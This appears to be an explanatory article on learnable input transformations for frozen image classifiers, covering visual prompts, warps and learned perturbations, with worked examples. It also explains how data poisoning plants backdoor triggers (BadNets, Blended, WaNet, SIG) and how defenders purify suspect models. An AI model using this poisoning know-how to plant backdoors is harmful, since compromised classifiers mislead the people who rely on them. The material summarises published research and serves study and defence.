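# Learnable Input Transformations for Fixed Models: Visual Prompts, Warps and Learned Perturbations, and Their Limits Against Backdoor Triggers

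## Fixed models, shifted inputs and backdoors

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It works best on pictures that resemble its training data. When new pictures look different, engineers can retrain the model or leave it alone and change the pictures. A *learnable input transformation*, usually written g, is a function that alters an input before it reaches the model. An optimiser tunes the function's parameters to improve the model's outputs. The function may add a pattern of pixel values, put a learned frame around the picture (a *visual prompt*) or move the pixels slightly (a *spatial warp*). The model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

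Tuning g requires a signal of success, which usually comes from the frozen model itself. This works well enough if the model is sound, but is more doubtful if the model has a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker planted during training and can later set off by putting a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, into an input.

### From pixels to a label, and back

Most of a classifier's layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer combines the features into one score for each class. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these two parts the feature extractor (φ) and the linear classifier (W), while *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them an encoder and a head. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising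 e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's *confidence*.

The usual measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes) and moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. The chain rule also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

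Suppose a toy picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The model computes the features h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.8 and h₂ = 2x₂ − x₁ = 0.2, and its final layer doubles them, giving scores of 1.6 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "stop". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.769 and 0.231. If the picture shows a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.231, or 1.46. Its gradient is +4.61 for x₁ and −4.61 for x₂, so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second should both lower the loss. Moving each by 0.1, with the model's weights unchanged, gives the picture (0.5, 0.5). Both scores are then 1, the probability of "stop" is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

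Training a transformation repeats this step many times, with the parameters of g in place of the two raw pixels. The step requires access to the model's internals. For models whose owners provide only outputs, Xiao and colleagues describe querying the model at two nearby settings of g's parameters and estimating the slope from the difference in loss.

### Why the inputs shift and the model stays

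*Distribution shift* means that the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists causes including changed sensors, changed surroundings, differences of domain and drift over time. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) includes examples of such shifts in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training set, wildlife photographs from camera traps not used in training, and a third collection whose test images came from different regions and years than its training images.

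Often nobody can retrain a model to handle shifted inputs. Users of an online service, for example, can only send inputs to its model. Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian wearing a learned pattern to be more visible to cars, without any access to the cars' vision systems. Even someone who has the weights may prefer not to change them. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, requires a lot of computation and storage for large models, and Xiao and colleagues warn that it can degrade what the model has already learned. With a small dataset, the model may also learn chance patterns in the new data. The evidence on that last point is mixed. On the tissue images, Bahng and colleagues got 89.8 per cent accuracy from a frozen model with a visual prompt, against 83.3 per cent from fine-tuning. Over all three shifted datasets, however, fine-tuning averaged 61.6 per cent and the prompt 58.1.

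Changing the inputs has its own drawbacks. Niu and colleagues note that methods which restore each test image step by step can add delay and remove content the task needs.

### How large is a change?

An unrestricted transformation could replace the picture with anything, so many methods set a *norm bound*, δ, on the difference between the altered input and the original. Three norms are common. L0 counts the pixel values that differ, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and L∞ is the largest absolute difference. In the toy example, the change (−0.1, +0.1) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of about 0.14 and an L∞ norm of 0.1.

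The choice of norm matters because two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. Turning a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels white changes 27 values from 0 to 1, which gives an L0 of 27, an L∞ of 1 and an L2 of 5.2. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives an L0 of 3,072, an L∞ of 0.1 and an L2 of 5.5. The patch is the smaller change by L0 and the larger by L∞, while the two are nearly equal by L2. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gives an everyday example of each kind of change: a sticker that makes a car react to a phantom stop sign is small in L0, and subtle doctoring of the photographs in an insurance claim is small in L∞.

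These figures assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Many papers use the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, and dividing their figures by 255 converts them to the scale used here.

### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers the many users who outsource training or download a finished model. The attacker copies a fraction of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them with the class the attacker wants (the *target class*) and puts them into the training set. Training then proceeds normally, lowering the loss over all the images. The network can reach a low loss on the clean images only by learning the ordinary task. Because the ordinary content of the poisoned copies points to a different label from the one they were given, a network with enough capacity also learns to predict the target class from the trigger.

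Gu and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Testing the model on clean held-out images, the check most buyers would run, therefore does not reveal the backdoor. Partial retraining does not necessarily remove it either. The same researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, whereas the trigger lowered the score of an equivalent model without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

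The attacker in *BadNets* controls the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker needs much less control. Without knowing the model or the rest of the data, they added about 50 poisoned samples to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, and more than 90 per cent of their triggered inputs then received the target label.

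### Four triggers

The trigger in *BadNets* is a small patch, which changes few pixel values but may change each of them a lot. For the digits, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. For the traffic signs, their triggers included a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

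Blended, one of the attacks by Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole image. It mixes a fixed pattern k, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the image x as αk + (1 − α)x. A small α makes the pattern faint, and since k and x both lie between 0 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than α. The attacker can poison the training set with a small α to make the pattern harder to notice, then use a larger α in the attack itself to make it more effective.

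*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a single image warp, fixed in advance, as its trigger instead of an added pattern. Nguyen and Tran make the warp by giving each point on a 4 by 4 control grid a small random displacement and interpolating a smooth movement for every pixel. Simple poisoning with warped pictures produced a working backdoor, but the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. To make only the exact warp set off the backdoor, they applied randomly disturbed versions of it to a fifth of the training inputs and kept the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 94.15 per cent of clean images correctly and put 99.55 per cent of warped ones in the target class.

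The fourth trigger, SIG, is a faint wave. In the formula given in *UltraClean* (2023), a paper on defences, the attacker adds Δ·sin(2πjf/m) to each pixel in column j of an image with m columns. Every pixel in a column changes by the same amount, so the wave appears as f soft vertical stripes across the image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, set Δ to 20 and f to 6 for traffic signs, and Δ to 40 for digits. If those strengths refer to the usual scale of 0 to 255, they are about 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1. SIG is also a *clean-label* attack. The attacker adds the wave to training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person who checks the labels finds no error.

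Whether a trigger is faint depends on its settings. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out the tampered images, 38.6 per cent of the warped ones passed as genuine, against 8.7 per cent of those with a patch, 2.7 per cent for SIG and 1.4 per cent for Blended. Nguyen and Tran invented the warp and chose the strengths themselves, but their comparison does show that people can notice a change even when its L∞ norm is low.

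### Two measures of a backdoored model

*Clean accuracy* (ACC) is the percentage of untampered test images that a backdoored model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the percentage of triggered images that it puts in the target class. ASR should exclude images whose true class is the target class, since a model without a backdoor would put them there too. An attacker wants both figures to be high, while a defender wants a high ACC and an ASR near zero.

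ACC and ASR do not show whether a defence restores correct predictions on triggered images. A defence may cut ASR to 1 per cent while the model still assigns those images to a wrong class other than the attacker's target. Measuring ASR also requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted it. The owner of a suspect model does not have it and can measure only ACC.

### Three uses, and the data each one assumes

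A learned input transformation can make a frozen model perform a new task. Learning the transformation requires labelled examples of that task, but no data from the model's original training set. Because the model still returns its old labels, someone must also decide what those labels mean in the new task. For example, Elsayed and colleagues made an image classifier count squares by using its first ten labels, which include sharks and ostriches, to represent the numbers one to ten. The transformation stays in place for as long as the model performs the new task.

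Correcting shifted test inputs is a different problem because the task is unchanged and the inputs have no labels. Cross-entropy with the correct class cannot be computed, so the transformation has to be trained on a substitute objective. Niu and colleagues describe several, including how sharply the model's probabilities favour one class. The original training images are typically unavailable too, although some methods keep summary statistics of their features or use an image generator trained on them.

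The third use is to prepare for a repair. A defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. The defender has a small labelled dataset, the *auxiliary data*, which is too small to train a new model but large enough for *purification*, which here means altering the model's weights to remove the backdoor. If the auxiliary pictures differ much from the original training data, the repair can reduce ACC. Wei and colleagues therefore adjust the pictures first, using a method called Guided Input Calibration. They keep the model frozen only while they train the transformation, and the repair then changes the model's weights.

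Wei and colleagues assume that the defender has no samples from the original training set that are known to be clean, which is what *without clean reference data* means. The auxiliary images may be clean, but the defender has no verified training samples to help check what an adjusted image has come to resemble. Having the original training set would not be enough, because it contains the poisoned images and the defender would have to find them. The defender therefore has to rely on the suspect model's own output.

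### From attack to repair

The technique began as an attack. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues placed small pictures in the middle of a large image and learned the pixels of the surrounding frame. This made six frozen classifiers, all trained on ImageNet photographs, count squares, read handwritten digits (95 to 98 per cent correct on test images) and classify CIFAR-10 photographs (59 to 69 per cent). They called this *adversarial reprogramming*, and one worry was that it could be used to steal computing services. Later researchers, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) recounts, reprogrammed models they could only query, and found that the method can outperform fine-tuning when data is scarce. In 2022 Bahng and colleagues used the same method without hostile intent and called it a visual prompt. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, learning one frame for each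 dataset raised mean accuracy over twelve datasets from 54.2 to 78.2 per cent. On ordinary image classifiers, the method fell some 40 points short of training a new final layer. By 2025 Wei and colleagues had named learned perturbations, visual prompts and spatial transformations as possible forms of g, in a procedure that uses a backdoored model to prepare the data for its own repair.

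## The forms a learnable input transformation takes

Training sets only the numbers in a transformation's formula, so the formula determines which faults g can repair. Two imaginary cameras make the forms easier to compare. One halves the contrast of every picture. A pixel that should have the value p comes out as 0.5p + 0.25, so black becomes 0.25 and white becomes 0.75. The other shifts every picture one pixel to the right and loses the last column.

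### Added perturbations

The simplest form is g(x) = x + ε, where ε holds one learned number for each pixel value, or 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing a number in ε changes the matching pixel value by the same amount, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is also the gradient with respect to ε. Software usually clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

A *universal* perturbation is the same ε for every picture. Once the optimiser has found it, applying it takes one addition per pixel value, even on new pictures. It can cancel a fault that adds the same amount to every picture, such as a constant colour cast, but it cannot repair the low-contrast camera, because that correction depends on the pixel's value. A pixel that arrives with the value c should have been 2c − 0.5, so the correction is c − 0.5, which is +0.25 for a pixel that should be white and −0.25 for one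 that should be black. The same position may be white in one picture and black in the next, so no single ε suits both. Nor can a universal perturbation repair the shifted pictures, because the correction at each position again varies from picture to picture.

A *sample-specific* perturbation is a separate ε for each picture. It can repair both cameras, because some ε turns any picture into any other. For the same reason, nothing in the formula makes the correct repair more likely than another picture with an equally low loss. The 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 would also need 30.7 million learned numbers and 10,000 separate optimisations. A perturbation for each class is an intermediate option, which Bahng and colleagues describe as "unadversarial examples". It requires knowing the class in advance, so it suits someone designing an object but not someone who needs the model to identify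 one.

*Butterfly Effect* (2017) reports small learned perturbations that raise a classifier's accuracy without changing its weights, and claims to be the first to show that such perturbations exist. One network generates the perturbation and a second rates it as good or bad.

In *Deep Perturbation Learning*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2023) perturbed the training images. Their method alternates between adjusting the perturbations and adjusting the network's weights to lower the average loss. They report better performance on six datasets covering classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each pixel). Because the network is not frozen, the gains come from the perturbations and the new weights together. The method also starts from the model's training set, and their released code, *2023 ICML DPL*, lists an additional "guide set" 5 per cent as large. A defender with a suspect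 model and no clean reference data could borrow the idea of shaping data to suit a model, but could not use the procedure as it stands.

### Frames and patches

A visual prompt is a universal perturbation confined to part of the picture. Its formula is g(x) = x + m·v, where v is the learned pattern and the mask m is 1 where the pattern lies and 0 elsewhere. For a picture with height H, width W and C colour channels, Bahng and colleagues count Cp² learned values in a square patch with sides of p pixels, and 2Cp(H + W − 2p) in a frame p pixels wide.

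Bahng and colleagues' standard prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840 values, three for each of 23,280 pixels, and covers 46 per cent of the picture's 50,176 pixels. Elsayed and colleagues had put a small picture inside a learned border. Bahng and colleagues instead enlarge each picture to the full 224 by 224, add the frame to its outer part, and set no norm bound on the frame's values.

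"Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models" compared prompt designs using a frozen CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. A pattern in a fixed place worked better than a patch placed at random. Accuracy rose with the size of the prompt up to about 70,000 learned values, then began to fall. A frame 30 pixels wide did best, which the paper attributes to objects usually being near the centre of a photograph. Even a one-pixel prompt, with three learned values, improved accuracy by 3 per cent.

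A frame can't correct the pictures from either camera, because the middle of each picture keeps its poor contrast or its shift. It can, however, add the same features to every input and so move the model's scores in a useful direction. This helps most when the pictures in a dataset resemble one another and differ from those the model already handles well. With CLIP, a prompt raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 5.1 to 88.4 per cent. On photographs of food, which vary more and which CLIP already classified well, accuracy fell from 79.8 to 78.9 per cent.

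*Token prompts* have a similar name but don't change the pixels. They are learned vectors inserted among the internal inputs of a transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of pieces. Using them requires access to the model's interior even after training.

### Kernels and frequencies

A *structured prompt* computes a change to the whole picture from a few learned numbers. *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception* (Tsai, Mao and Yang, 2023) uses the formula g(x) = x + λ·conv(x, k), where x is the picture and the kernel k is a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 grid of weights. At each pixel, conv(x, k) is a weighted sum of the values of that pixel and its neighbours, with the same weights used across the whole picture. The strength λ is also learned, within a set range. If all three colours share one 3 by 3 kernel, the prompt has ten learned numbers.

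One of Tsai and colleagues' starting points is a sharpening kernel with 5 in the centre, −1 above, below, left and right, and 0 in the corners. Suppose a dark area with the value 0.4 meets a bright one with the value 0.6 along a vertical edge. The kernel gives 5 × 0.6 − (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8 for a pixel just on the bright side and 5 × 0.4 − (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2 for one just on the dark side. The step across the edge grows from 0.2 to 0.6, which counteracts blurring.

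The kernel is the same for every picture, but the change it makes depends on the picture, so it can do things that a universal perturbation cannot. With λ = 1, a kernel with −1 in the centre and 1 to its right replaces each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, which repairs the shifting camera. A shift of two pixels would need a 5 by 5 kernel. For the low-contrast camera, a kernel with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere doubles every value, which restores the contrast but leaves every pixel too bright by 0.5. The formula has no constant term to correct this. Kernels also do little for damage that is not local and uniform. Tsai and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 71.1 to 88.2 per cent for zoom blur but fell from 45.1 to 43.4 per cent for the blocky artefacts of JPEG compression.

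Tsai and colleagues also tried low-rank prompts, added patterns where each colour is the sum of a few layers. Each layer is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. On a 32 by 32 picture, a layer takes 32 numbers for the column, 32 for the row and one for the layer's strength, so three layers take 195 numbers per colour. Such a pattern can form bands and grids but few fine irregular details. When Tsai and colleagues allowed more layers (a higher rank), the learned pattern ended up further from the true corruption. At equal rank, the convolution kernel came closer to the true corruption than the added pattern did.

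A *frequency-domain prompt* edits a picture's Fourier transform, which represents the picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. A simple version multiplies the amplitudes of the lowest-frequency waves by learned factors and transforms the result back into pixels. The Fourier transform and its inverse consist of additions and multiplications, so gradients pass through them. A 5 by 5 block of the lowest frequencies holds 25 coefficients per colour. Because pixel values are real, 24 of these form 12 mirror pairs, and each pair must share a factor. This leaves 13 free factors per colour, or 39 across the three colours.

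Each factor alters the whole picture, so 39 numbers can correct uneven lighting or a broad loss of contrast. They cannot sharpen an edge, because they leave the high frequencies unchanged. They also cannot undo a shift of the image, which changes the phases but not the amplitudes, apart from effects at the border. A prompt that also learned phases or covered more frequencies could make more kinds of corrections, but it would need more parameters.

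### Moving pixels

For each output position (xₜ, yₜ), a spatial warp computes a source position (xₛ, yₛ) in the input image and takes the value there. Moving each input pixel to a new position instead could leave some output pixels with no value and others with several.

Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, compute the source position with six parameters:

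xₛ = θ₁₁xₜ + θ₁₂yₜ + θ₁₃
yₛ = θ₂₁xₜ + θ₂₂yₜ + θ₂₃

This is an *affine* warp. Setting θ₁₁ and θ₂₂ to 1 and the rest to 0 leaves the picture unchanged. Both coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, so raising θ₁₃ from 0 to about 0.06 moves every source position one pixel to the right in a picture 32 pixels wide, which corrects for the camera's shift. Setting θ₁₁ and θ₂₂ to 0.5 enlarges the middle of the picture to fill the whole area. Other values rotate or skew the picture. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe a version with three parameters (one scale and two shifts), one with eight that handles changes of perspective, and thin plate splines, which bend the picture smoothly between control points.

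The source position usually falls between pixels. *Bilinear sampling* then takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, with a weight for each neighbour of

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

Suppose the source position is column 2.3, row 5.6, in ordinary pixel coordinates. The calculation is as follows:

| Neighbour (column, row) | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
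| (2, 5) | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.056 |
| (3, 5) | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.072 |
| (2, 6) | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.168 |
| (3, 6) | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.144 |

The weights add up to 1, and the new pixel has the value 0.44. If the source position moves right to column 2.4, the weights shift towards column 3 and the value becomes 0.48. The slope is therefore 0.4 per pixel of movement. An optimiser needs this slope because it links a change in position to a change in pixel value, and the frozen model's gradient links the pixel value to the loss. For an affine warp, the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to θ. A change in θ₁₃ moves every source position by the same amount, so the gradient for θ₁₃ is the sum of the contributions from all the pixels.

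Copying the nearest pixel would not work, because the slope would be zero everywhere except at jumps, where it does not exist. For example, the value would be 0.4 at column 2.3 and stay there until the position passed column 2.5, where it would jump to 0.8. Bilinear sampling has only a kink where the position crosses a whole-numbered row or column, and Jaderberg and colleagues use the slope from one side of it.

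The slope depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero in a patch of even colour, and only edges and texture provide guidance. It also reflects only the four nearest pixels, so gradient steps may not find a correction that lies many pixels away. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that shrinking a picture can also produce false patterns (*aliasing*), because the sampler skips the pixels between widely spaced source positions.

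No warp can repair the low-contrast camera. A weighted average of grey values between 0.25 and 0.75 is never black or white.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained the classifier together with a small "localisation network" that computed a separate θ for each picture. On rotated handwritten digits, adding an affine warp cut the error of a convolutional network from 1.2 to 0.7 per cent. On digits with elastic distortions, the affine warp cut it only from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent, and a thin plate spline cut it to 1.1. With a frozen model, one could train the localisation network alone or learn a single θ for all pictures, which takes six numbers for an affine warp.

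A *flow field* gives every pixel its own movement instead of applying a shared formula. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), each output pixel has a learned pair (Δu, Δv), the horizontal and vertical distances to its source position. Bilinear sampling then computes the pixel's colour from the input pixels around that position. The three colour channels move together, so a 32 by 32 picture needs 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues learned a new field for each picture, while *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a single field for all pictures.

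With so many independent movements, a flow field can tear a picture apart. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues therefore add a smoothness penalty to the loss. For every pixel p and each of its neighbours q, the penalty is

√[(Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²],

and the total is the sum over all such pairs. Two neighbours that both move one pixel to the right add nothing. If one moves and the other stays, the term is 1, and if they move one pixel in opposite directions it is 2. The penalty thus measures stretching and tearing, not distance, and shifting the whole picture by ten pixels costs nothing. A weight τ, which they set to 0.05, balances the penalty against the goal of the optimisation.

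Their flows were designed to fool classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the flows made one network predict a chosen wrong class in 99.56 per cent of attempts and another in 98.84 per cent, while people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. Replacing the attacker's goal with a helpful one turns the method into a repair tool with the same power over the model's output. The penalty does not ensure that the repair looks like a change of shape or viewpoint. According to *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), optimised flows tended to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than move whole shapes, whatever the value of τ. That paper replaces the penalty with a bound on the size of the flow.

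### A network in front of the model

The most flexible forms compute a new picture with a small network. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, blend the network's output with the original picture:

g(x) = γ·[τx + (1 − τ)r(x)] + β

Here r is a stack of 3 by 3 convolutions with normalisation steps and simple non-linear functions in between. τ sets how much of the original remains (it is unrelated to the τ in the flow penalty). The scale γ and the shift β have one value for each colour. Mummadi and colleagues start with τ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, so that g(x) = x and the model performs exactly as before until training begins. Because the factor 1 − τ is zero at the start, the gradient for the weights of r is also zero, and r can't begin to learn until the optimiser moves τ away from 1.

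The scale and shift alone repair the low-contrast camera. With γ = 2 and β = −0.5, a pixel with the value c becomes 2c − 0.5, a correction that a universal perturbation could not make. This takes six numbers for a colour picture. Moving or sharpening anything requires r, whose parameter count depends on its design and not on the size of the picture. For example, three convolution layers from 3 colours to 64 channels, 64 to 64, and 64 back to 3 have 1,792 + 36,928 + 1,731 = 40,451 parameters.

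Mummadi and colleagues tested whether g undid a corruption by comparing its output with the clean picture, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Similarity rose from 0.135 to 0.347 for random black and white specks, and from 0.545 to 0.765 for reduced contrast. It fell slightly for blur. With motion blur, for example, it dropped from 0.622 to 0.603, although the classifier's accuracy rose by almost one point. A transformation can therefore help a model without bringing the picture closer to the original. Mummadi and colleagues also adjusted the classifier's normalisation layers, so their model was not strictly frozen.

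A U-Net is a larger network of the same general type. It shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. The shrinking lets each number deep in the network depend on a wide area of the picture. Direct links carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. One 3 by 3 convolution between two sets of 512 channels has 2.36 million parameters, so U-Nets often have many millions. They can recolour, redraw and move parts of a picture. Engineers often train such networks on examples of both the new pictures and the kind they want to produce. Bahng and colleagues note that this kind of translation requires both datasets. The second is unavailable without clean reference data.

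### Freedom and unwanted patterns

The table compares the forms on a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. Unless otherwise noted, each form applies the same learned values to every image.

| Form | Learned values | Repairs low contrast? | Repairs a one-pixel shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 3,072 | No | No |
| Sample-specific perturbation | 3,072 per picture | Yes | Yes |
| Frame one pixel wide | 372 | No | No |
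| 3 by 3 kernel with strength λ | 10 | Contrast but not brightness | Yes |
| Factors for slow waves | 39 | Partly | No |
| Affine warp | 6 | No | Yes |
| Flow field | 2,048 | No | Yes |
| Scale and shift per colour | 6 | Yes | No |
| Three-layer convolution network | about 40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| U-Net | often millions | Yes | Yes |

The forms that can repair both cameras can also change a picture in many ways that no repair requires. With a sample-specific perturbation in front of a ten-class model, the optimiser adjusts 3,072 values, but the loss depends on them only through ten scores. At least 3,062 independent directions of small change therefore leave all ten scores unchanged, to a first approximation, and the loss does not constrain them. In the remaining directions, any change that improves the scores lowers the loss, whether it removes fog or adds a texture that happens to suit the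 model. An affine warp has only six directions, which move, turn, resize or skew the picture. It can still do harm, for instance by zooming in on a corner and cutting out the object, but it cannot add a new texture.

Using the same perturbation for every picture also constrains the optimiser. A sample-specific perturbation only has to suit one picture, but a universal one has to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, and a pattern that helps with a single picture lowers that average only slightly.

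How much freedom a transformation can safely have depends on how well the training loss measures the real goal. Tsai and colleagues compared full-size pixel prompts with their small kernel on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where the unaided model had an error rate of 58.2 per cent. Training on the true labels cut the error to 42.0 per cent with the pixel prompts and 49.6 per cent with the kernel. They also trained on a substitute loss that needs no labels but is only related to the real goal. This cut the error to 52.4 per cent with the kernel but barely changed it with the pixel prompts, which reached 58.0 per cent.

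However, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to the risk, because it does not reflect how far each value may move or how strongly the model reacts to the change. A one-pixel prompt on a colour picture has three values, fewer than an affine warp, yet a single bright pixel worked as a trigger in *BadNets*.

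## Training the transformation through the frozen model with labelled data

With labelled examples, the goal is the same as in ordinary classifier training, except that only the transformation changes. Call the frozen model f, the parameters of the transformation θ and the cross-entropy loss L. Given n pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the optimiser looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

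(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ; θ)), yᵢ).

Training searches only over allowed values of the transformation's parameters θ. The allowed set may, for example, keep pixel values between 0 and 1 or impose a norm bound.

### One update, step by step

Take the two-pixel stop sign from the first section, (0.6, 0.4), on which the toy model has a loss of 1.46. Let the transformation be g(x) = γx + β, starting from γ = 1 and β = 0, and let γ range only from 0.8 to 1.2. One update has four steps:

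1. *Forward pass.* The software computes g(x), runs the frozen model on it and calculates the loss, 1.46.
2. *Gradient to the pixels.* The chain rule carries the gradient back through the model's layers to the transformed picture. It is +4.61 for the first pixel and −4.61 for the second.
3. *Gradient to the parameters.* Raising γ changes each pixel in proportion to its value, so the gradient for γ is 4.61 × 0.6 − 4.61 × 0.4 = 0.92. Raising β changes both pixels equally, so its gradient is 4.61 − 4.61 = 0.
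4. *Step and projection.* With a step size of 0.5, γ moves to 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. That lies outside the allowed range, so the software sets γ to the nearest allowed value, 0.8.

The transformed picture is now (0.48, 0.32), the probability of "stop" is 0.277 and the loss is 1.28. In pseudocode, with h(y) as the model's label for the correct answer:

```
θ ← starting values, for example those that make g(x) = x
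repeat for N passes over the data:
    for each batch of labelled pictures (x, y):
        x′   ← g(x; θ)
        loss ← average of L(f(x′), h(y))      # f stays frozen
        G    ← gradient of loss with respect to x′
        q    ← gradient of loss with respect to θ, from G by the chain rule
        θ    ← θ − η · q
        θ    ← nearest allowed value to θ
    if the loss over all the data is the lowest so far, save θ
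return the saved θ
```

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, used only the sign of each gradient, so each update changed every pixel value in the learned pattern by the same amount, η. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, avoided the projection by learning unrestricted numbers and passing them through a function whose output lies between −1 and 1. Bahng and colleagues trained their visual prompts for 1,000 passes over the data, with a step size that started at 40.

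Freezing the model saves only part of the memory used in training. The software no longer stores gradients and optimiser state for the weights, but it must still backpropagate through every layer. As Xiao and colleagues point out for token prompts, it therefore has to keep the layers' intermediate results, which usually take up most of the memory. The same holds for changes to the pixels, because they come before the first layer.

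### An adversarial attack in reverse

An adversarial attack on a classifier looks for a small perturbation that raises the loss on the correct label. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, write the attack and its helpful counterpart side by side:

attack: choose ε to *maximise* L(f(x + ε), y)
help: choose ε to *minimise* L(f(x + ε), y)

Adversarial attacks and training a helpful input transformation both use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its input, but the attack steps in the direction that increases the loss, while training steps in the direction that reduces it. The sensitivity to small input changes that makes a classifier easy to attack therefore also makes its accuracy easy to improve with a learned transformation.

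Salman and colleagues applied this to objects whose appearance a designer controls. They learned a square patch for each class. At every update, they pasted the patch on a picture of that class at a random position, size and angle, then adjusted the patch's pixels by gradient descent through a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The random placement trains the patch to work wherever it appears. On ImageNet photographs, a patch covering a twentieth of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3 per cent. They then tested patched pictures under 15 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, that were not used in training. Accuracy was on average 31.7 percentage points higher than on corrupted pictures without a patch.

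They also learned surface textures for computer models of a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry. To pass the gradient through the program that draws the object, they replaced the program with a linear approximation. The classifier recognised the textured objects more often in a flight simulator, including in simulated snow and fog. A learned texture on a landing pad helped a simulated drone land more reliably.

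In a physical test, they printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed the objects from many angles. The share of photographs classified correctly rose from 22 to 83 per cent for a toy racing car, 67 to 83 for a model aeroplane, 39 to 56 for a coffee pot and 22 to 44 for an eggnog carton.

Whoever attaches a patch must already know the object's class, so the classifier may be responding to the patch more than to the object. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a designer who controlled every pixel could write the label into the picture.

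### Giving old labels new meanings

For a new task, a *label mapping* h assigns one of the model's old labels to each new label, and the loss uses h(y) in place of y.

The simplest mapping is arbitrary, like the one Elsayed and colleagues used for counting squares. Zheng and colleagues likewise match the ten digits in order with the first ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They drop the other 990 scores and take the highest of the remaining ten as the prediction.

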